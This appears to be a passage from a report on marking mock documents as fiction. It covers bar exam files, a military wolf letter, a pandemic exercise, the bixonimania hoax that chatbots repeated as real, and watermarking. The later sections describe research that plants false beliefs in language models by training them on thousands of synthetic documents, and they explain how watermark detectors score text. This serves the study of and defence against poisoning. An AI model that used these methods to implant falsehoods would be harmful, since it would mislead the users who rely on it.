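But the word "Franklin" does not appear on the page where a police officer describes the crash. Anyone who saw only that page could mistake it for part of a real transcript. In a copy on Connecticut's bar admissions website, the page is also marked "Not for public distribution" and "Do Not Copy". These words protect the examiners' copyright, but on a page separated from the rest of the file they might suggest a leaked court record.

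A running header with the court's name would fix this without affecting the exercise, since real transcripts often have headers. An AI system could add one to every page of a mock court file. The voicemail in the Dawson case is harder to mark because a recording has no header. The caller would have to mention an invented place, or the recording would need a spoken introduction.

### Does training have to look real?

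An obviously invented setting may distract students or make the lesson harder to apply. There seem to be no experiments comparing Franklin with a real state, so the closest evidence comes from medical training. *High-fidelity simulation in healthcare education* recommends plausible, believable scenarios and warns that learners may lose concentration if a scenario lacks authenticity.

Researchers use "fidelity" for how closely a simulation matches reality, and it can be of two kinds. Fidelity of appearance is how much the materials look like the real thing, while fidelity of task is how closely the learner's work resembles the real work. A surgical box trainer, a simple box in which students practise with instruments, looks nothing like a patient, but it lets them practise many of the hand movements used in an operation.

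*Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* combined 27 studies that compared simulation with conventional teaching. The researchers measured the benefit in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary.

| Training | Studies | Students | Advantage over conventional teaching | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
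| High-fidelity virtual reality | 17 | 718 | 0.89 | 0.67 to 1.11 |
| Low-fidelity box trainers | 10 | 392 | 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.94 |

Both methods helped considerably. The difference between them was not statistically significant (P = 0.28), but that does not prove that they work equally well. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests the true difference could be anywhere from 0.14 in favour of the boxes to 0.50 in favour of virtual reality. The comparison is also indirect, because the two groups of studies varied in their students, procedures and length of training.

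Other reviews are similarly mixed. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* reports that high-fidelity simulation improved immediate results in advanced life support training, but that its benefits for long-term memory and real clinical work remain uncertain. For beginners, simpler simulations could match or exceed those results with the right task and a structured discussion afterward. *When teaching procedures in simulation, do simulation adjuncts translate to better performance?* also describes it as unclear how closely training must resemble the real setting.

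Some clinicians value realistic surroundings. In interviews for *Authentic roles matter*, anaesthetists and intensive care nurses said that training in their own workplace, with familiar equipment, helped them apply what they learned. The interviews recorded participants' impressions and did not measure their later performance. An earlier study of maternity staff found less preference for either setting.

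Pico, Evain and colleagues (2026), in *From Realism to Learner Engagement*, argue that trainers should match fidelity to the purpose of the lesson instead of making everything as realistic as possible. Their article is an opinion piece, but it draws on a 2012 review by Norman and colleagues, which found that fidelity had little effect on whether learning carried over to other settings. They still want some details to be accurate, because if a test result that normally takes 20 minutes arrives in two, trainees may make decisions that would be wrong on a real ward. The equivalent detail in the Hale file is the order of the shooting, the proposal and the wedding, since the argument about Hale's motive depends on it.

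All of this research concerns medicine, and none of it tested invented place names. But changing "Ohio" to "Franklin" seems unlikely to do much harm, because it alters a legal exercise much less than replacing a patient with a box alters a surgical one. Bar examiners evidently accept the change even in a test used to help decide who may practise law.

Pico and colleagues also describe a "fiction contract", in which learners agree to treat the exercise as real after the instructor has explained its limits. The MPT instructions and the briefing for Midlands judges serve a similar purpose. Because students already know that the case is invented, a teacher can use conspicuous markers without spoiling the lesson, but the agreement cannot protect an outsider who comes across the papers later.

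### What the invention costs

An invented state is unsuitable when the lesson is about the law of a real one. The State of New Jersey's *Trial Ad Skills* (2016) describes a course for government lawyers that used a mock case but followed New Jersey's own rules of evidence and procedure. The parties could be fictional, but the lawyers needed practice with the rules they would use at work. Students who learn from Franklin's statutes also have to remember not to cite them in a real court.

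Writing a good case file takes a lot of work. Aspen Publishing's *NITA Case Files* catalogue has 102 entries, with individual files priced at $67. AMTA released its 2025–26 case, about a death on a reality television show, in August 2025 and issued revised versions in September, December and January, according to its *Case Updates*. Most of this work would be needed wherever the case was set, because the organisers have to correct errors and give both sides a reasonable chance. Using an invented state adds little work, especially when writers can reuse the same one every year.

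AI could further reduce the work of writing the supporting statutes and precedents. The teacher would need to check them for consistency, since an accidental contradiction could change the answer to the exercise.

### When the appearance is the lesson

A border officer learning to recognise forged Dutch passports needs to know exactly what a genuine one looks like, and setting the exercise in an invented country would remove those details. Some related skills don't depend on the country. Although a passport from Utopia, the fictional state used in international specimens, could not show trainees where the hologram belongs on a Dutch passport, it could teach them to look for a replaced photograph or a wrong check digit.

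Trainers in this field protect the public mainly by controlling who has the documents. Governments give other countries' border authorities specimen passports, usually with "SPECIMEN" printed or punched across them. An agency can keep these in a locked collection with seized forgeries, record who borrows each one and count them at the end of a class.

Registers of documents can also restrict access to their most sensitive information. The European Union shares details of genuine and forged documents through a system called FADO, much of which is reserved for officials. Its public counterpart, PRADO, shows selected security features of genuine documents. A hotel receptionist can use PRADO to learn what to look for without seeing everything that would interest a forger.

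Simulated phishing messages raise a different problem. Phishing uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, and many employers send staff harmless imitations to see who clicks. A message headed "training exercise" would warn everyone and make the test useless. Even an address ending in ".example" could reveal the test to careful employees, who are most likely to inspect a link.

Trainers therefore delay the disclosure until someone acts on the message. The link leads to a page that explains the exercise, often with advice on what the employee should have noticed. Some services also put an identifying code, a forensic marker, in the message's hidden technical data so that the company's security staff can recognise the test. If an employee forwards the message to a friend who clicks the link, the friend will normally see the explanation too.

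This works because the trainer chooses the recipients, owns the web page and can end the exercise. An AI system that gives a finished message to an anonymous user controls none of these things. The recipients are unknown, and the user could replace a training link with a real phishing site. A promise to reveal the exercise afterwards is worth little because the system can't ensure that it happens.

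For an open classroom exercise, the system can still write a useful example, such as a message from the Exampleton Savings Bank with an urgent demand, a request for a password and a link whose visible text doesn't match its real destination. Students can find all three warning signs even though the bank doesn't exist and the address ends in ".example". For a lesson on forged identity papers, the system could use a Utopian passport to teach general skills and direct students to PRADO for the features of real documents.

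These defaults leave some legitimate needs unmet. A trainer who needs a covert phishing test or a close replica of a current passport cannot use a conspicuously marked version. It is better to use the AI system inside a service that already has the necessary controls. In a phishing test, the model could write the message while the employer's training platform supplied the link, restricted delivery to the employer's staff and showed the explanation when someone clicked.

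## Two training exercises that the public took for real

Trainers who use unmarked mock documents rely on those documents staying inside the exercise. In 2020, Canadian army reservists lost control of one, an official-looking warning about wolves, and people in Nova Scotia found it in their mailboxes. In 2022, social media users shared a published training scenario as proof that someone had planned a real disease outbreak, although the scenario had been described as fictional and began in an invented country.

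### The wolf letter

The Halifax Rifles, a reserve unit, held an exercise at Camp Aldershot in Nova Scotia on 26 and 27 September 2020. Some soldiers specialised in influence activities, attempts to change what people believe or do. They wanted to test a new loudspeaker system by playing wolf howls to other troops, according to the Government of Canada's *Operation LENTUS*, a set of briefing notes on military activities. To make the wolves more believable, they wrote a letter on the letterhead of the province's Department of Lands and Forestry. They planned to control who received it and collect the copies afterwards.

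In the letter, dated 19 September, the reservists claimed that the department had released eight grey wolves in August and that the pack had moved into the Annapolis Valley in search of prey. Global News reported that they listed supposed sightings at real places, including Starrs Point, Cambridge Station and Aldershot itself. They signed the letter as a "large mammal biologist", according to The Canadian Press. VICE's *Military Incompetence Unleashed a Wolf Psyop on Unsuspecting Canadians* adds that the letter had a forged logo and a real government employee's name and contact details.

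Copies reached mailboxes in Kings County, and a member of the public alerted the department. Ruskin's *Emails obtained by CBC News show effort to quash rumour* reconstructs what happened on 7 October. At 9:58 a.m. the department's head of wildlife emailed senior officials that nobody had released any wolves. By 10:15 the province's security manager was in contact with the police, and at 11:23 the department tweeted that the letter was fake. The province had contacted federal officials within minutes of hearing about the letter, but the armed forces took three days to offer an explanation. By 12 October, provincial staff were sharing a CBC News article that traced the letter to the reservists.

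The defence department apologised "unreservedly" to the province and its residents, and a brigadier-general apologised personally to the provincial minister. Harjit Sajjan, the federal defence minister, said that the letter's creation "was wrong and should never have occurred", according to VICE News' *Canadian Military Halts 'Influence Activity' Training After Wolf Psyop Gone Wrong*. He also paused such training.

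The reservists had added the letter at the last minute without following the established approval process, according to the Government of Canada notes. VICE reports that the province had not consented either. The military was still investigating why nobody had marked the letter as an exercise document, and a brigade spokesman said he did not know how it had reached civilians. Some of the records were evidently still unpublished in October 2024. A professor was then taking the defence department to court for documents, including those on the wolf exercise, according to Monash University's *Media contributions*.

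### What a resident could have noticed

The letter's only signs of fiction were accidental. It contained errors such as "untook" for "undertook" and "pray" for "prey", and its date was a Saturday, when government offices are normally closed. But genuine notices contain spelling mistakes too, and few people would look up the day of the week. Even an impossible date, such as 31 September, might have failed as a sign of fiction, because among the misspellings it would have looked like another mistake.

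Some residents may have known that grey wolves no longer live in Nova Scotia, but that was consistent with the letter, which was about bringing them back. The idea was not absurd, since Karen Beazley, a professor at Dalhousie University, had studied it in 2016, though she concluded that the province had too little connected habitat, prey and public support.

Using a real department made the letter believable, but it also gave residents someone to ask. Ismay reports that people called the department's office in Kentville. This was a poor substitute for a marker because it worked only for people who were suspicious or worried enough to call. The tweet, which showed an image of the letter alongside the correction, was similarly limited because the copies in people's homes remained unmarked.

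It is not clear how many residents received the letter or believed it. The mayor of Kings County called it "clearly a spoof", but he said so after the province had exposed it.

A marker need not have spoiled the exercise. The soldiers knew they were in training, so they could have listened for wolves even if the notice had come from the "Exampleton Wildlife Office". If the organisers wanted them to believe the wolves were real, the letter was more like a phishing test, but without a link to an explanation. The reservists' only safeguard was to collect every sheet of paper. If the name of the exercise and a telephone number had been printed on the back, the province would at least have known whom to call.

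### Monkeypox in Brinia

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held its exercise online with the Munich Security Conference in March 2021. Nineteen senior figures from health, industry and security watched fictional news videos and discussed how the world should respond. Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac (2021) published the scenario that November in *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats*.

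In the scenario, terrorists from the invented country of Arnica release an engineered monkeypox virus in neighbouring Brinia on 15 May 2022, and the disease spreads around the world. Two more invented countries, Dranma and Cardus, show the results of acting early and of doing little.

On 13 May 2022, two days before the date of the fictional attack, British health officials told the World Health Organization about two real cases of monkeypox, the disease now called mpox. Cases soon appeared in other countries where the virus did not normally circulate. A Facebook post on 21 May claimed that NTI had "accurately predicted" the epidemic, according to HKBU Fact Check's *The Nuclear Threat Initiative report did not predict monkeypox outbreak* (2022). Three days later, NTI called the match "purely a coincidence" in a statement. Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn't mean outbreak was planned*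 (2022), from late August, describes many Facebook posts that still treated the exercise as evidence of a plan.

The real outbreak was very different from the scenario. It involved a known natural strain, and by 10 August the World Health Organization had counted 27,814 laboratory-confirmed cases and 11 deaths, or about 0.04 per cent of those cases. In the scenario, 8.5 per cent of patients die.

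The table compares the markers in the two documents.

| Feature | Wolf letter | Monkeypox scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent author | A real department that had not written it | NTI, its real author |
| Place | Real villages | Invented countries, then the whole world |
| Subject | A real animal | A real disease, in an invented strain |
| Date | An ordinary recent date | Future dates that later arrived |
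| Statement that it is fiction | None | "Fictional" on several pages, but not on the timeline page |

The gap in the last row mattered because HKBU Fact Check found that the image in the Facebook post was page 10 of the report, which contains the timeline. That page uses the word "Scenario" in several places and mentions Brinia once, but the word "fictional" appears only on other pages. As with the police officer's testimony in the Franklin bar exam file, one page was separated from the markers around it.

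The name "Brinia" was also a weaker marker than "Exampleton", because it sounds like a country a reader might not have heard of. Whoever made the image left the name out of the Chinese caption laid over the page, which gave only the disease, the dates and the numbers of cases and deaths. A marker can therefore disappear when someone summarises a document, even if the document is unchanged.

NTI could have reduced these risks by printing "fictional exercise" across the timeline and inside each box. It later added a notice headed "Have questions?" to its web page announcing the report, but anyone who saw only a screenshot of page 10 would miss it.

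### Future dates and impossible dates

When NTI published the report on 23 November 2021, its dates showed that it was fiction, because readers could tell that an attack dated 15 May 2022 had not happened. That date passed less than six months later, and the report remained online without this sign that the attack was invented.

The page's timeline included case numbers for December 2023, so a reader in May 2022, when the posts were spreading, could not take it for a record of events. This may explain why people shared it as a prediction or a plan instead of as news.

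The expired date did more harm than an ordinary past date would have. The scenario would have attracted less attention if the fictional attack had been set in May 2019, because no new outbreak would have matched it. By choosing a date in the near future, the organisers took the risk that something similar would happen at about that time.

If the exercise had set its attack on an impossible date, such as 31 June 2022, nobody could have pointed to a real event on that day. But readers may take such a date for a typing error and correct it to 30 June or 1 July. An impossible date also causes trouble in an epidemic model, which depends on the number of days between events.

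Counting days from the attack avoids both problems. The table converts the NTI timeline in this way.

| Date in the scenario | Situation | Day count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2022 | Attack in Brinia | Day 0 |
| 5 June 2022 | 1,421 cases, 4 deaths | Day 21 |
| 10 January 2023 | 70 million cases, 1.3 million deaths | Day 240 |
| 10 May 2023 | 480 million cases, 27 million deaths | Day 360 |
| 1 December 2023 | 3.2 billion cases, 271 million deaths | Day 565 |

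Day counts would have given the participants the same information about how fast the disease was spreading. Like the YR-0 codes in law-school case files, they also let organisers reuse a scenario without updating it. They don't show the season, which can matter for a disease that spreads faster in winter, but the organisers can state that the attack happens in late spring. Writing "15 May 20XX" would have been less effective, because people could still have matched the day and month to the real outbreak.

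A future date can be a sufficient sign of fiction in a short-lived document, such as a handout that a teacher collects at the end of a lesson. If the document will stay online, the organisers would need a date so distant that the document is unlikely to mislead anyone by the time it arrives. A pandemic set in 2322 would meet that test, but participants might wonder why the hospitals and vaccines were still those of 2021.

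### People who knew it was an exercise

Many of the people who shared the NTI scenario knew that it was an exercise. Science Feedback's *Monkeypox outbreak triggers conspiracy theories on social media* describes two popular videos whose makers knew this. One of them, a musician called An0maly with more than 1.5 million Facebook followers, compared the scenario with Event 201, a coronavirus pandemic simulation held in New York in October 2019. He claimed that people at such meetings rehearsed a pandemic and then "rolled out the plan". The other, who calls herself Amazing Polly, found the similarities "a bit too coincidental".

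This is a different mistake from believing the wolf letter. Residents no longer had a reason to fear wolves once they learned that the letter came from a training exercise, but An0maly already accepted that the monkeypox scenario came from an exercise and thought the exercise itself was suspicious. Printing "fictional" on every page would not have changed his mind and might even have supported his argument, since he saw powerful people meeting to rehearse a disaster as part of the plot.

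The claim that NTI had predicted the outbreak falls somewhere in between. Someone who saw only page 10 could mistake an invented timeline for a serious forecast, and a clearer label would have corrected that. But it would not have stopped people from noting the resemblance. According to Muller-Heyndyk (2022), in *False*, the New York Post knew about the exercise and still called it "eerily" similar to the real outbreak.

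The resemblance is less surprising than it looks, because NTI chose monkeypox as a plausible threat from several options its expert advisers had offered. Nigeria had been dealing with an outbreak since 2017, and Britain and the United States both had cases in 2021. "Purely a coincidence" is therefore a fair description of the matching dates, but not quite of the matching disease.

NTI also runs these exercises repeatedly, so it has more chances to match a real event. It used pneumonic plague in 2019, influenza in 2020 and Akhmeta virus, a relative of monkeypox, in 2022. NTI (2025) describes an exercise on AI and the life sciences as the fifth in the series. The 2020 exercise took place just after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency, though NTI had been planning it for months. People who saw only the monkeypox timeline had no reason to think about the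 plague scenario, which did not come true.

Changing the scenario could have made the accusation harder to support. Using day counts instead of calendar dates would have removed the matching date, and an invented disease would have removed the matching name. But organisers who invent a disease must supply its symptoms, its method of spread and any existing vaccines, and experts can draw less on what they already know. NTI said it wanted a virus with different features from the one that causes COVID-19, so that participants would think about new problems. An invented virus could also have done this, though with more preparation.

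Even these changes would probably not have satisfied people like An0maly. His comparison with Event 201 relied only on a coronavirus exercise having come before a coronavirus pandemic, not on a matching date. Any useful pandemic exercise will resemble a real pandemic in some way, and a determined reader can treat that resemblance as proof.

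## An invented disease that chatbots reported as real

In 2024 and 2025, chatbots told users about bixonimania, a skin condition that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had invented it. Her team had posted two mock research papers about the disease, in which they described the patients as made up and claimed funding from a "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation".

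Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* treats the episode as a sign that chatbots are vulnerable to misinformation even when it is "painfully obvious". That may be true, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the chatbots may never have read the parts that made it obvious the disease was fake.

### How the disease reached the web

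Osmanovic Thunström teaches students, mostly in medicine and psychology, how language models work. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said that few of them understood where the training data came from. She wanted an example they could follow from a loose mention on the web to "a full-blown disease" in a chatbot's answers. She started with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has copied web pages since 2007 and supplies much of the text used to train language models.

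She wanted the material to look credible to software and to people who did not read closely. She invented a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to give weight to both. She also mentioned the disease in blogs. The team talked to doctors and patients about how to limit the harm.

The team put two posts on Medium, a blogging site, and two papers on Preprints.org, a server for research that has not been peer reviewed. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes software that recognises the disease in photographs of eyelids with 92 per cent accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial in which volunteers spent up to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp for four weeks. It reports a 15 per cent increase in their eyelid pigmentation, compared with less than 2 per cent in the control group.

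Much of the medicine mentioned alongside the invented disease is real. Dark skin around the eyes and conjunctivitis are both common complaints. The first paper claims that doctors often confuse conjunctivitis with bixonimania, and that most patients recover after wearing blue-light glasses for two weeks. Someone with an eye infection who believed these claims might put off seeing a doctor.

### Where the markers were

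The lead author of both papers is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that Osmanovic Thunström translates as "the Lying Loser". Neither his university, Asteria Horizon, nor its city exists. The disease's name is also odd, because "-mania" is an ending from psychiatry. The table shows where the other signs of fiction appear.

| Part of the paper | *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* | *Bixonimania* |
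|---|---|---|
| Title | None | "r-BS design" |
| Abstract | "Blue light" of 500–700 nanometres | The same, and skin types "Q and Z" |
| Introduction | None | The same wavelengths |
| Methods | "Fictional individuals" in the photographs | "Fifty made-up individuals" |
| Results | "This entire paper is made up" | "Made-up individuals" |
| Discussion and conclusions | The disease is "made up" and has a "fictional nature" | Skin type "Q-Z" |
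| Funding | Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery" | The same |
| Acknowledgements | A professor's lab on the USS Enterprise | Two characters from the sitcom *Silicon Valley* |

The abstracts contain only forensic markers. Light of 500 to 700 nanometres runs from green to red, and the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin, has types I to VI. Most readers would have to look up both facts.

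The plain statements come later. Four of the first paper's ten sections describe something as fictional or made up, as do three of the second paper's twelve, counting the abstract but not the funding and other end matter. Only the first paper says that all of it is invented. The server's summary page for *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* has only the abstract and publication details, so a person or program that stopped there would see neither the plain statements nor the comic funders.

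### What the chatbots answered

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", according to Smithsonian magazine. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Some of the questions included the name bixonimania, while others were only about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

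Osmanovic Thunström's account is milder than the headlines. When she described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out, and when it asked about screens, she said she used them a lot and was thinking about buying blue-light glasses. The chatbot then went through other conditions, including kinds of hyperpigmentation, before it reached bixonimania. A patient who asked about pink eyelids would probably have seen several real conditions suggested first.

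Neither the interview nor the Smithsonian article says how many questions the team asked or what share of the answers treated the disease as real. The quoted answers show that the error happened, but not how common it was.

### The article that cited the trial

A peer-reviewed journal article also presented the disease as real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in Mullana, India. Patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. The researchers described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure", and cited the mock trial.

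Smithsonian magazine takes such citations as a sign that scientists had not read the papers. That is likely, but the trial the Indian researchers cited contained no statement that the whole paper was invented. They may have read only its abstract, which calls the fifty made-up individuals "participants". An AI system could also have supplied the sentence citing the trial.

The citation left out some of the jokes. The reference list gives the lead author as "Izgubljenovic L", which drops the "lying" half of the name, and it does not name the funders. It does include "r-BS design", which was in the paper's title, but evidently nobody at the journal questioned it.

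Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, since a peer-reviewed source now mentioned it. This is plausible, but in the interview she doesn't compare their answers from before and after its publication. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. Eleven days later Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content".

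### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Blog posts about bixonimania begin to appear on Medium |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT give the answers quoted by Smithsonian magazine |
| 26 April 2024 | The first paper goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second paper goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | The Indian researchers' article appears |

In April, the first paper was online for only the last five days, and the second appeared too late to affect any answer that month. Unless the team questioned the chatbots in those five days, neither paper could have affected the April answers. The chatbots probably got their information about the disease from the blog posts, but when an interviewer asked Osmanovic Thunström what clues she had left, she described only those in the papers. The April answers are therefore poor evidence that chatbots read "this entire paper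 is made up" and still reported the disease as real.

Later answers are better evidence, because by 2025 a chatbot could have found both papers and the journal article. But the team couldn't measure the effect of the markers, because it had no second invented disease with equally credible papers and no jokes or admissions. The bixonimania answers alone can't show whether the markers worked. If chatbots had repeated the unmarked disease in 60 per cent of answers and bixonimania in 20 per cent, the markers would have prevented most of the errors, but if both figures had been 60 per cent, the markers would have been useless.

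Publishing an unmarked medical hoax would be hard to justify, so researchers would do better to run this comparison on a closed collection of pages. The original test would no longer work on the open web, because Wikipedia now has a page about the bixonimania hoax.

### Reading a page and training on it

A chatbot can get information about a disease in two ways. The first is training, in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the text in a huge collection of documents. Developers normally gather this text months before they release a model, so a chatbot available in April 2024 had almost certainly not been trained on blog posts from March.

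The other way is web search, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The software looks for relevant pages, adds text from them to the user's question, and has the model write an answer from both. Many of these systems split pages into passages of a few hundred words and give the model only the ones that best match the question.

If someone asked such a system what bixonimania was, the abstract of the first paper would match the question very well because it opens with a definition. The admission that the paper is made up is in a passage mostly about the software's accuracy, so that passage would probably rank lower. The model could then summarise the abstract faithfully and still give a false answer. There is no evidence that this happened with bixonimania, but an outside observer couldn't distinguish such an answer from one given by a model that had read the admission and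 disregarded it.

If the marker is missing from the passage that the model receives, the document's writer can add it there, but moving the marker will not help if the model already receives it and disregards it.

### Training on documents labelled false

Slocum and colleagues made the comparison that the bixonimania experiment lacked, but for training rather than search. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. For each false claim, they generated 40,000 documents, such as mock academic papers, news articles and textbook pages, each about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They then trained the model on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

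One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. After training the model, the researchers asked it questions about baking and used a second model to judge whether its answers fitted the false claim or the truth. They call consistent agreement with the false claim "belief", without assuming that a model believes things as a person does.

They then repeated the training with clear signs that the material was false.

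| What the researchers added | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| A sentence at the top of each document, warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Weaker for egregious claims, little or no change for more plausible ones |
| The same warning, with a summary of which parts were false | The same |
| A statement that this was a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | No reduction except for egregious claims |
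| A warning inside mock conversations with a chatbot | No reduction except for egregious claims |
| An instruction at the top of each document to pretend that the claim was true | No belief in egregious claims, and weaker belief in others on one of the tests |
| The same instruction in mock conversations, but not in the later test | The claim did not take hold |

An egregious claim, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, contradicts basic knowledge. Bixonimania is a much more plausible falsehood, because screens do emit blue light, many people worry about it, and no web page could have contradicted the story before March 2024. If this result applies to bixonimania, a warning at the top of each paper would have made little difference to a model trained on many such papers.

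When the researchers asked whether a document was trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised the document as false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either do not use this ability during training or absorb the claim despite it. Both explanations are plausible because training teaches a model to predict the next word, so it will become more likely to produce "450°F" after "bake the cake at", even if the document began with a warning.

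The instruction to pretend may have worked in conversations because it gave the model a role to learn. The researchers think the model associated the false claim with that role, so its ordinary answers were not affected. The writer of a mock document cannot rely on this, because the model's developer decides what format the document takes in training.

"Makebelievistan" resembles the invented countries in some mock documents, but the researchers used it only in a disclaimer at the top, which could be removed without changing the rest of the text. They did not test documents in which an absurd country appeared in every paragraph, as Franklin does in parts of a bar exam file.

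Slocum and colleagues did test invented people and institutions, comparing versions of the documents with famous real names, believable fictional names, or no names. They found no difference in how much models believed the content. A university like Asteria Horizon would therefore probably have little effect either way on whether a model believed a document it was trained on. Osmanovic Thunström had expected a university to add credibility, and she may still be right about search, where the software has to choose between sources. Earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which Slocum and colleagues cite, also suggests that models can learn to favour sources that look reliable.

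These results apply only loosely to a single mock document, because false beliefs usually began to appear at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, whereas bixonimania appeared in two blog posts, two papers and one journal article. A teacher who posts one invented article is unlikely to produce a false belief in a model. The risk is more realistic if a company publishes thousands of mock documents about the same invented fact.

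Slocum and colleagues also have some evidence from a setup closer to web search. They put a false claim in the instructions that a model receives before a conversation, rather than training the model on it. The model used the claim in its answers, but often gave it up when asked to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it. A chatbot that finds a mock paper through search may also be able to reject it if something prompts it to check. A model trained on the inverse cube law was similarly inconsistent. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

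### What people learn from stories

People may also remember false facts from stories they know are fictional. If a character in a short story names the wrong city as a country's capital, for example, a student might later give that answer in a general knowledge test.

People can sensibly learn from fiction because it may contain accurate details. A novel with an invented detective may describe the streets of Paris accurately, but readers can't tell from the word "novel" on the cover which details are true. Similarly, when a mock medical paper mixes an invented disease with real symptoms, readers can't tell from a label calling it fictional whether blue light really harms the skin.

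A more specific label could tell readers that both the disease and its link with blue light are invented. Slocum and colleagues included that kind of detail in one version of their warnings, and it made little or no difference to the models' belief in plausible claims. But their result is about training models and may not apply to people.

### Putting the marker in the claim

A marker for a machine reader has to be in the text that the machine receives. With web search, that may be an abstract, a table or one paragraph. An author cannot know which passage the software will retrieve, so every passage that states the false claim and could be quoted alone needs a marker. Passages without that claim, such as the first paper's explanation of cross-validation, don't need one.

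The simplest way to mark the disease as fictional is to put the marker in its name. If the team had called it "fictional eyelid syndrome", the word "fictional" would have appeared in the titles, the abstracts and nearly every paragraph. It would also have appeared in the Indian researchers' article, which kept little more than the disease's name and supposed cause. "Exampleton eyelid" would be a worse choice, because real diseases are also named after places and a reader in another country might not notice that this place is made up.

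A paraphrase can still drop the name. A chatbot could tell a user that blue light turns eyelids pink without mentioning the disease. To prevent this, the author has to make the cause fictional too, for example by blaming the light of Exampleton's second moon. This makes the claim egregious, and in the training experiments a plain warning helped only against egregious claims.

Many lessons would work just as well with such changes. *Bixonimania* could be a good exercise in finding the flaws in a clinical trial. Its abstract divides fifty participants between two groups, but its participant table lists fifty in each. The table also gives the exposure group an average pigmentation score of 7 and the control group 4, although these are supposed to be baseline scores, from before anyone had used the lamp. Changing the lamp to one that imitates a second moon would make neither problem harder for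 students to find.

A mock paper for a lesson about real worries over screens would need to refer to real blue light. The author could then add a phrase such as "in this invented trial" to the abstract, main results, conclusions and table captions. These phrases would make the writing clumsier, and someone who wanted to pass the paper off as genuine could delete them. But they would give both a hurried researcher and a search-based chatbot a chance to notice that the finding is false.

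Even thorough marking may not be enough when models are trained on mock documents. Slocum and colleagues put their warnings at the start of documents and conversations, so it is unknown whether a marker in every sentence would work better. Until someone tests that, it is safer to keep mock documents out of the training data. A teacher can share them on a password-protected class page, and a website owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers, including Common Crawl's, not to copy certain pages. The request does not apply to copies on other sites, so the documents still need their own markers.

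## Statistical watermarks compared with signs of fiction in the content

A developer who wants to keep mock documents out of training data cannot check billions of web pages by hand. A statistical watermark lets software recognise text from a particular AI system, even though a reader sees nothing unusual. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark at least some of the text their chatbots write. But a watermark only shows where the text came from, so a genuine letter written by a chatbot can have one too.

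### How green-list watermarking works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to leave a pattern in these choices. The big chatbots now use newer methods, but this one is easier to follow, and readers can check its arithmetic with a calculator.

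1. The software puts the most recent token through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a number that looks random. The formula serves as the key, and the developer can keep it secret.
2. The software uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split changes from token to token, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
3. The software raises the scores of all the green tokens by a fixed amount, then picks a token as usual.
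4. Later, a detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens in the text. It does not need access to the model.

In the researchers' main tests, the third step multiplied a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. Suppose a model writing a story is equally likely to choose "bowl" or "plate". If "bowl" is green and "plate" is red, the chance of "bowl" rises from 50 to 88 per cent. On a receipt, the model may give "00" a 99.9 per cent chance of following "$22." Even if "00" is red and every alternative is green, the model will still write it 99.3 per cent of the time. This design is sensible because a larger multiplier could change the price.

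The detector then calculates a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens in the text, T is the total number of tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will use about γT green tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually differs from γT by chance. A z of 4 means the count is four standard deviations above γT. A count at least that high occurs by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 4 as their threshold.

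If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a 200-token story would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A story with 130 green tokens has 30 more than expected, which gives a score of 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2, so the detector would flag it.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens with a small language model and detected the watermark in 98.4 per cent of them at this threshold. Most of the misses were passages where the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing text it had memorised.

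### Why a receipt has too little room

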